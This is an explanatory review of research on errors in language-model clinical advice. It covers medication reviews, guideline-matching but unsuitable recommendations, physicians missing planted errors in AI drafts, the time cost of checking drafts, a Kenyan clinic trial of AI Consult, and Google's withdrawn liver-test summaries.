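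The potentially severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and heart failure who was taking verapamil. The model recommended stopping the drug immediately because it can worsen heart failure. But verapamil was probably controlling her heart rate, so the clinician wanted to find out why she was taking it and consider a safer replacement before stopping it. The prompt may have contributed to this error too, since its example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", though the reason given there was an interaction with a beta-blocker.

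### Other models on the same records

Normand and colleagues also compared six configurations of four models. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against lists of problems and actions drawn from the clinician's feedback.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.426 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.334 |
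| MedGemma 27B | 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 |

MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, did somewhat better than Gemma but much worse than a smaller general model. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting above medium did not improve its results, because it then flagged more problems that did not exist.

The comparison favors gpt-oss-120b because the clinician wrote the feedback while reading that model's answers, and the same model then turned the feedback into the answer key. If Gemma found a real problem that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had mentioned, the scorer would count it as wrong. The comparison also covers only overall scores, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the five causes of failure persisted across models.

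All of these models are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Much stronger models now exist, but they still make some of the same errors. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked a documented allergy or a drug the patient was already taking. In other cases, they failed to recognize poor kidney function from laboratory results and adjust the prescription. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

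### Advice that matches the guideline and is still wrong

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, measured agreement with guidelines and agreement with physicians separately. Their patients were in intensive care in San Diego and at risk of needing a breathing tube. The two main alternatives to the tube were high-flow nasal oxygen, which delivers warm oxygen through prongs in the nose, and noninvasive ventilation, which pushes air into the lungs through a tight mask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a guideline summary, clinical notes, recent measurements and a separate statistical model's recommendation, then made its own.

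Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. The model's recommendation matched the guidelines in 19 (95%) but matched the physicians' overall verdict in only 13 (65%). The physicians found errors or important omissions in 11 of the model's explanations and judged that two of these could lead to severe harm or death.

In some of the disagreements, the model had not recognized a contraindication to the mask, such as vomiting blood, reduced alertness or failure of the right side of the heart. The guidelines recommend mask ventilation for a flare-up of chronic lung disease when the blood is too acidic (pH 7.35 or lower). A patient can meet this criterion and also be vomiting blood, which the mask could force into the lungs. A model that missed the bleeding would follow the guideline for the lung disease correctly but recommend the wrong treatment for this patient.

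This failure was partly due to the study's prompt, which Lu and colleagues did not design to emphasize contraindications, because a doctor often has to assess them at the bedside and they may not be in the record. The researchers plan to have clinicians go through a checklist before acting on the advice.

The 65% also reflects reasonable differences of opinion. Each physician agreed with the model in 14 to 17 of the 20 cases, and the physicians did not always agree with each other. The researchers also chose varied and difficult cases, including some where the two models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary patients.

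A recommendation can therefore match a guideline and still be wrong for the patient. The patient may have a second disease that the guideline does not cover, or may already have received the treatment, like the patient with sepsis for whom GPT-3.5 ordered the standard fluids again. The guideline may contain an exception in another section, such as a looser target for people over 80. The recommendation may also apply only after someone has confirmed the diagnosis or discussed the treatment with the patient. A grader whose answer key contains only the main recommendation would mark all of this advice correct.

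### Missing targets, vague advice and overtreatment

Some advice agrees with the guideline only because it is too vague to contradict it. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the records of 70 outpatients from two Chinese hospitals. The models included GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old. Experienced general practitioners graded the diagnoses and treatment plans.

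In the 28 cases that called for a treatment goal, the models omitted it in 11 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 18 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3). Nearly all of them failed to give target ranges for blood pressure or blood glucose. A test that checks only for wrong numbers would miss these omissions, which also leave the next clinician with no way to tell whether the treatment is working.

Lifestyle advice was often just as general. Most models told patients with high blood pressure to eat a "sodium-restricted diet" without giving a limit. The researchers gave at most 5 g of sodium a day as an example of a better answer, but they appear to have meant salt. The usual limit is 5 g of salt, which contains about 2 g of sodium.

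There is less evidence of overtreatment. In the published example, Qwen2.5-7B, a very small model, prescribed two blood pressure drugs and two cholesterol-lowering drugs to a patient who did not need the combination. The models left out a main drug much more often. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5 of the 70 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 24. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, performed about as well as general practitioners with less than five years of experience, but only two such doctors took part.

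### Standard advice as a safe default

A model should arguably follow the guideline when it is uncertain, because guidelines draw on trials and suit most patients, and a reviewer can check a standard recommendation more easily than an exception made by the model. More than 90% of the rated NHS failures would have caused mild harm or none. A model that often departed from guidelines might make fewer errors in frail patients but more in other patients.

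However, the default often works worst for the patients who most need a medication review. In the NHS study, the model's average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on four or fewer drugs, but 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The model also scored lower on older patients and those with more diseases, though the three factors overlap too much to separate their effects.

Fixed rules without a language model have the same weakness. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (2026), a review of prescribing in older adults, reports that software can apply standard criteria to a whole population, but that criteria from one country transfer imperfectly to another. In the NHS study, the clinician agreed that the problem a safety rule had identified needed action in only 51 of 73 cases (70%). Agreement depended on the rule:

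| Rule | Cases in which the clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with a peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Verapamil or diltiazem with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |

Standard advice seems to be a safer default for firm contraindications than for monitoring, though the numbers are small. A hospital may have done a liver test that appears overdue in the general practice record, but a painkiller that can make an ulcer bleed is dangerous wherever the doctor prescribed it.

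Even when a drug is clearly contraindicated, stopping it immediately can be dangerous. The clinician agreed with every warning about verapamil or diltiazem in heart failure, but the most dangerous recommendation in the study was to stop verapamil immediately in a patient with heart failure. A safer default would be to flag the combination and ask why the patient takes the drug before changing it.

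## Experiments on whether clinicians notice the errors

A clinician who reads a draft before acting on it could stop a wrong target, a late test or a contraindicated procedure from reaching the patient. To test this safeguard, researchers have examined whether clinicians find errors in a draft and, separately, whether they can tell that a machine wrote it. A doctor who recognizes a chatbot's style may still miss a wrong INR target.

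### Errors planted in replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use AI to draft the answers, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 such drafts. Four contained a serious error:

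- The draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The draft overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A child had typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Two thirds is barely above 13 in 20, so the errors must have been about equally hard to catch, even though one was a spelling mistake and another involved a medical emergency.

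Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. Edits to a draft are therefore weak evidence that somebody checked its medical content.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because doctors would see fewer of them.

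The study had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft, so it does not show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. The sample was also small, and 13 misses among 20 physicians are compatible with a true miss rate from about 41% to 85%. Physicians may take less care in a simulation than with real patients.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half served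 as the comparison group.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given some wrong advice also chose the correct diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

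These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three was about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

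The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice, because part of the gap may come from right advice helping the group that received it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

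*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of physicians' answers from before and after they saw a model's answer. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (confidence interval 51% to 78%) and abandoned it in the other 35.4% of cases. The interval is wide probably because the model was seldom wrong when the physician was right.

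The results differed sharply depending on the sources cited with the model's answer:

| | No cited source seemed to support the answer | At least one cited source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Some may have accepted the answer for other reasons and then judged the source leniently, so the citation did not necessarily cause the switch. The pattern is still worrying for retrieval tools, which can cite a real but outdated document to support a wrong number.

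Other kinds of explanation may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

#### Treatment decisions

Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested the treatment decisions of 223 doctors in two online experiments. *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite recovery data* (Khusainov, 2026), a news report in Russian, describes the method. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven benefit. An AI system classified each invented patient as more or less likely to respond to the drug. The doctor then decided whether to give it, and afterwards learned whether the patient had recovered.

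Many doctors kept following the classification even though they could have worked out from the recoveries that it was wrong. In one experiment, participants did not recognize that the drug had no effect.

Doctors on a real ward would get even less feedback. Clots on a mechanical valve are rare even when the INR target is too low, so a wrong target could go unnoticed for a long time if the hospital relied on bad outcomes to find it.

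Some evidence is more favorable to human review. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of its answers. Cardiologists overseeing the model detected most of the invented statements, and cardiologists who worked with it made fewer errors overall than those who worked without it. But many of the invented statements were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and the doctors were working in their own field, with detailed test results they could check the answers against. In Kenyan clinics, by contrast, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues identified ended up in the final notes.

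### How far replies and diagnoses stand in for plans

None of these experiments planted a wrong target range or recheck date in a treatment plan, so they only partly indicate how often clinicians would notice one. There is reason to think clinicians would miss these errors more often. In the ketoacidosis case, the message described the child's symptoms, and a doctor who read it carefully could see that the reply did not fit. A wrong INR target of 2.0 to 3.0 conflicts with nothing else in a plan. Doctors see that range every day, and they would notice the error only if they knew the patient's valve type and remembered the target for it.

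A treatment plan is also longer than a portal reply, and a reader who checks the main drug may skim the rest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that trainees and doctors outside their specialty agree with wrong output more often than specialists do. Both findings would apply to a junior doctor checking a draft warfarin plan on a night shift.

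More than one person usually reads a hospital plan, whereas a reply to a portal message goes straight from one doctor to the patient. A pharmacist who checks doses all day would probably catch a 250 mL bolus of 23.4% saline, and a nurse might question it too. But pharmacists have less reason to question a follow-up date, and perhaps nobody will look at it again until the test is overdue.

### Whether clinicians can tell that a machine wrote it

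Vladic, Nopp and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models vs thrombosis experts*, had ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Le Chat Pixtral Large and three specialists answer the same questions about blood clots in the veins. Thirty-seven physicians then rated the answers and guessed who had written each. They could not reliably tell the models from the experts. They rated the models' answers to patients' questions higher than the experts'. On clinical decisions, they preferred DeepSeek-R1 to the experts and rated the other two models about the same as the experts.

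The questions about clinical decisions were based on only three cases, which MedUni Vienna's *Artificial intelligence on a par with thrombosis experts* (2025) lists as a young woman with a clot in a deep vein, a young man with a clot in the lung and no risk factors, and a cancer patient with bleeding complications. A model could do well on all three and still give the wrong target range or monitoring interval for a less typical patient.

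In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, 49 primary care doctors and other clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania each read 20 replies to patients, ten by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5, a much older model. They did slightly better than chance at telling them apart, correctly identifying 73% of the GPT-3.5 replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies.

The staff correctly identified 73% of GPT's replies, but this figure overstates how well they could tell the two sources apart, because they also attributed half of the doctors' replies to GPT. Overall they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they attributed a reply to GPT, they were right about 59% of the time.

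Other readers have recognized chatbot writing more easily. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' advice on drugs, and all three evaluators consistently identified ChatGPT's answers when they had to choose between the two sources. The evaluators were co-authors of the study and may have known more about chatbots than most doctors. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, 35 academics read pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Medical experts picked the right author in 31 of 43 attempts (72%), and humanities experts in 17 of 26 (65%). Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, which suggests that readers relied more on style than on medical content.

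#### A Turing test for ventilator treatment

The largest test of this kind has no published results so far. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of AVA, an AI system that recommends treatment for patients on a ventilator who have sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. In the test, 350 critical care clinicians from six US hospitals are to read nine cases each. Every case comes with a treatment profile, either AVA's recommendation or what the patient's real clinicians did, and the reader has to say which.

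The researchers plan to use equivalence testing. An ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because there were too few readers, whereas an equivalence test requires evidence that the readers' accuracy is within a set margin of guessing. With over 3,000 judgments, the study should be able to provide that evidence if clinicians cannot tell the difference.

Gazola and colleagues argue that passing the test would be a strong early sign that the recommendations are safe and appropriate. This would be convincing if unsafe treatment usually looked artificial, but the experiments with planted errors give little reason to think it does. The clinicians who treated these patients may also have made mistakes, and a system that copied those mistakes would pass. The protocol partly addresses this by also asking readers to rate how safe and appropriate each profile is.

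### Cues that a machine wrote the plan

The most likely cues that a language model drafted a plan are a wrong number, an unsafe procedure, and wording that is generic or tries to cover everything. Few studies record which cues readers used. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* did not examine how readers recognized ChatGPT's answers, but suggests answer length, clinical depth, style and how easily a doctor could act on the advice as possible cues.

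Wrong numbers are not a useful cue that a machine wrote a plan, because they do not appear much more often in machine-written plans than in human ones. In the West Bengal diabetes study, GPT-4 and the physicians got doses wrong about equally often, so a wrong dose would have been almost no help in identifying a plan's author. In the London audit, late or missing colonoscopies were four times as common with routine booking as with the tool built on a language model, so this error would have pointed to a human.

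Unsafe recommendations may be a better cue with some models. For example, inventing a patient's frailty to justify a catheter valve is an unusual mistake for a heart team. But the Florida oncologists gave their own plans and GatorOnco's the same average safety score, so this cue would often fail too with a good model.

Generic or exhaustive wording has more support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found that 37% of AI replies to general messages in primary care fell short in gathering information, for instance by not asking a useful follow-up question. But 30% did this well, and the study did not score doctors' replies the same way. A busy doctor may also skip the follow-up question or paste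 in a standard paragraph.

A prompt can also remove most stylistic cues. The Pennsylvania researchers told GPT-3.5 to stay under 150 characters if possible and to ask for missing information. The staff still did somewhat better than chance, so length cannot have been the only cue.

Being able to recognize machine writing would not help a clinician find these errors, because style does not indicate whether the next INR test should be in one week or four. In the Pennsylvania study, clinicians who were better at spotting GPT did not rate the replies significantly differently from the other clinicians. A doctor who associates machine errors with clumsy prose may check a draft less carefully when it is short, specific and well written.

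### Why researchers rewrite plans before rating them

Recognizable style is a bigger problem in studies that compare models with doctors. A rater who thinks a chatbot wrote a plan may mark it down for that reason, or mark it up for its polish. Evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* could tell the sources apart, so its finding that physicians gave better drug advice may partly reflect what the evaluators expected of ChatGPT.

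Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried to prevent this by rewriting the plans. Patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with the AI, AMIE, before an urgent appointment. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. For 98 patients, the researchers compared this plan with the one in the doctor's notes.

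The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro put both plans into the same template, with diagnostic steps, treatment steps and follow-up, because doctors write notes in fragments and abbreviations while chatbots write full, orderly lists. They also cut both lists of possible diagnoses to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer. AMIE ran on Gemini models too, so the rewriting probably moved the doctors' plans towards the chatbot's style more than the reverse.

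Panels of three internists then rated each pair and guessed which plan came from which source. They guessed right 59% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49% to 69%, which just includes the 50% expected by chance. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Since the template had removed most differences in style, these judgments probably reflect the content.

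Rewriting can change a plan's medical content. If Gemini changed an INR target range of 2.0–3.0, the raters would judge a number that the author never wrote, so the researchers checked 270 rewritten outputs for changes in meaning. The template also hides faults that matter in a clinic, such as padding that makes the important line hard to find. Rewritten plans can therefore be used to compare medical content, but they cannot show whether a doctor would notice an error in the original draft.

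### Which lines to check

A doctor cannot find a wrong target by reading the plan more carefully. The check has to use the patient's record and a current guideline. For the invented woman with a mechanical mitral valve, it would look like this:

| Line in the draft | Fact to find in her record | Value to look up |
|---|---|---|
| INR target | type and position of the valve, other clotting risks | target in the current guideline edition |
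| Glucose target | recent low readings, type of ward | local target range and its exceptions |
| Date of the next INR test | drugs started or stopped in the past two weeks | retest interval after that change |
| Lumbar puncture | anticoagulants and the time of the last dose | how long before the needle each drug must stop |
| HbA1c goal | frailty, episodes of hypoglycemia | goal for frail older adults |

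This list works for numbers and procedures in the draft, but not for omissions, which have no line to check. Sánchez describes a habit that would help with both. The clinician forms a view before consulting the system, then investigates any disagreement. A doctor who had already noted "retest INR this week" would notice if the draft gave four weeks or no date. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework, and no trial has shown that it reduces errors in drafted plans.

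Software design can also direct attention to these lines. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, drafts reports on how well patients with chronic diseases are following their treatment. When data are missing, the draft notes the gap instead of filling it with a guess. The review page puts a chart of the patient's data beside the sentences it supports. The physician ticks a box to confirm the drugs and picks the follow-up interval from a menu. A physician who has to choose the interval is less likely to accept a wrong one by default, although the study did not test this.

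### What checking costs

The time a draft saves is:

time saved = time to write from scratch − (time to read the draft + time to check it + time to edit it)

Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to write a plan, six to look up facts and guideline values and four to type. A model's draft takes one minute to read and one to edit, so it saves eight minutes if the doctor trusts every line. If the doctor checks every line, looking things up still takes six minutes, and the draft saves only two. Checking a few recommendations that the doctor would never have made could use up those two minutes.

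Measured time savings on portal messages are small even without this much checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds. Opening a guideline to confirm a single target would probably take longer than that. Across the 35 studies in the scoping review, time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

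In the largest study of editing, Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors in a rural health system. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians would write. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or wrong medical details. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

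Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. But a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may spend longer than it would take to write the message from scratch, and Burdick guesses that the share of text needing changes must fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. These figures are impressions, since the study measured how much text would need editing and the team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing it. Training the models on a mix of physicians' and AI replies reduced editing by 26%.

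Drafts that need little editing do not necessarily save physicians time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed only about 8% of the content. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a 10-point scale, where 5 meant no change from writing the reports themselves. Writing a report usually takes at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians check everything because they remain responsible for the drafts, however accurate the drafts are.

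This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers asked the physicians about time but did not report timing them. One of the three physicians felt that the drafts saved a little time. The physicians found no safety-critical problem in any report, but since the researchers planted no errors, this could mean either that the reports were safe or that the physicians missed something.

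By contrast, many of the 20 physicians in the portal study sent faulty drafts without changing them. The setting may explain part of the difference, since three volunteers testing a new tool on mostly high-risk patients have good reason to be thorough. A doctor with a full inbox has to choose what to check, and it would be sensible to look up the few numbers and procedures that could seriously hurt the patient and skim the advice on diet and exercise.

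Legal rules leave doctors little room to delegate the check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". However, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who corrects an INR target can at least document the reason by noting the guideline and the patient's valve type beside it.

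## Errors and outcomes in deployed systems

Once a system is in use, researchers can measure patient outcomes instead of guessing what a wrong plan might have done. The best evidence of this kind comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians have used AI Consult, an LLM-based tool, since February 2024.

### A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool's second version in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same electronic record without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the advice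 for one patient might apply it to the next.

The officer writes the notes, diagnosis and treatment as usual. GPT-4o then reviews these entries instead of drafting them, and returns a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer can ignore. Its errors reach a patient only if the officer changes a plan because of them, or takes a green signal as confirmation that a bad plan is safe. A tool that wrote the first draft could do harm in more ways, so the trial's safety results do not automatically apply to such a tool.

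The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

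Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, meaning no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. If patients at such a clinic did worse for other reasons, they would raise the AI group's raw failure rate.

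The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The officers' records did improve. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that a treatment plan received a better rating were 1.71 times as high with the tool. Antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly.

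### The advice behind the red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, the signal for a critical concern.

| Rating of the advice | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

About one red alert in 24 came with advice that was at least somewhat unsafe. The review covers only cases in which the model objected to what the officer had written, so it cannot show how often the model gave a green signal to a plan with a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose. The ratings also do not separate wrong doses, targets and dates from other faults.

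Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the tool's first version and found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 records. Of the 115 harmful responses, 54 recommended an inappropriate medicine, 37 left out a critical possible diagnosis and 6 contained a wrong or unsafe dose. The officers' notes, written before they consulted the model, had dosing problems in 61 of the same records. The model made fewer dosing errors than the officers, although it may also have recommended fewer doses.

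In the trial, officers followed the red-alert advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officers' decisions justified in 28.4% of cases. Since officers followed 195 pieces of advice in full, at least 521 of the 716 decisions judged unjustified involved advice that they followed partly or ignored. They usually erred by making too little use of sound advice rather than through automation bias, which would have led them to accept too much bad advice.

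The review of the first version seems to point the other way. Officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only about 22% of the helpful ones. When the researchers audited the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the model had endorsed, or failed to correct, an error already in the officer's notes. This may explain the difference, because an officer could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, while helpful advice usually required a new decision.

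### Why an earlier study found fewer treatment errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost the same tool in 15 of the clinics, across 39,849 visits. The study ended on April 18, 2025, four days before the trial began. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group.

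The two results are compatible because the earlier one is based on errors in the record, while the trial's primary outcome was treatment failure. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most errors that a physician can find in a record evidently cause no failure that shows up within two weeks.

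If every treatment failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a difference of fewer than three patients per 1,000. A trial would need roughly 45,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more after allowing for similarities between patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 in each group.

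Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients are also poor judges of whether a prescription was right. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

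Coaching may also account for some of the difference. During the first month of the earlier study, before Penda began coaching, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers then showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with colleagues. The trial introduced no such incentives.

Some officers in the trial's control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study and may have kept good habits from using it. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning. The share of visits in which an officer's first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed about the same in the other group.

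The 13% figure may overstate the improvement in care. The tool prompted officers to write longer notes, and a reasonable decision looks better when the notes include the reasons for it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Some officers complained about protocol-like advice. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another wanted the guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies to match Kenyan guidelines.

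### Rare and delayed harm

Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones. If researchers observe no events of some kind in n patients, a standard approximation for the highest rate still compatible with the data is:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

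For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, this gives about 0.064%, or one in 1,560. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 250 patients a year across Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits, and a trial of this size could still have recorded none. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognize a harm caused by the tool, which is difficult when the patient was already ill.

Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospitalization could require more than 100,000 patients. They and the other parties involved decided not to extend the trial, because of the cost and logistics.

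Enrolling more patients of the same kind would still not have tested for many of the errors that matter most in long-term treatment. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients analyzed (1.5%) were over 55, and 60% had a febrile or infectious illness, so few can have had a mechanical heart valve or a frail older person's glucose target. The 14-day follow-up was also too short to show the harm from a wrong monitoring interval. If a plan schedules a liver test six months late, the patient may still be well when the research assistant calls.

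### Google's "normal" ranges for liver tests

People who look up their own test results often have no clinician to catch a wrong range. In January 2026, the Guardian reported on Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that appear above search results. According to Storyboard18, an Indian news site, the summary for a question about the normal range for liver blood tests listed numbers without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, says it identified the problem in early 2025.

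A list of normal ranges can falsely reassure a patient if a range on it doesn't suit that patient. ALT, for example, is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. Some specialists put the healthy upper limit at about 33 units per liter for men and 25 for women, while many laboratories use a limit of about 50. A woman with a result of 45 would fall within a general range that ends at 50, even though her result is almost twice the stricter limit for women.

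The second is that a result can be truly normal in a person with serious liver disease, as Edwards (2026) points out in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*. In an advanced case, few working liver cells may be left to leak the enzyme, so a normal result cannot rule out disease on its own. The British Liver Trust is concerned that people with no symptoms will see a "normal" result and skip the follow-up appointment where a doctor might have found the disease.

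Google removed its AI summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. A spokesperson declined to discuss individual removals but said the company acts when summaries lack context or don't meet its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

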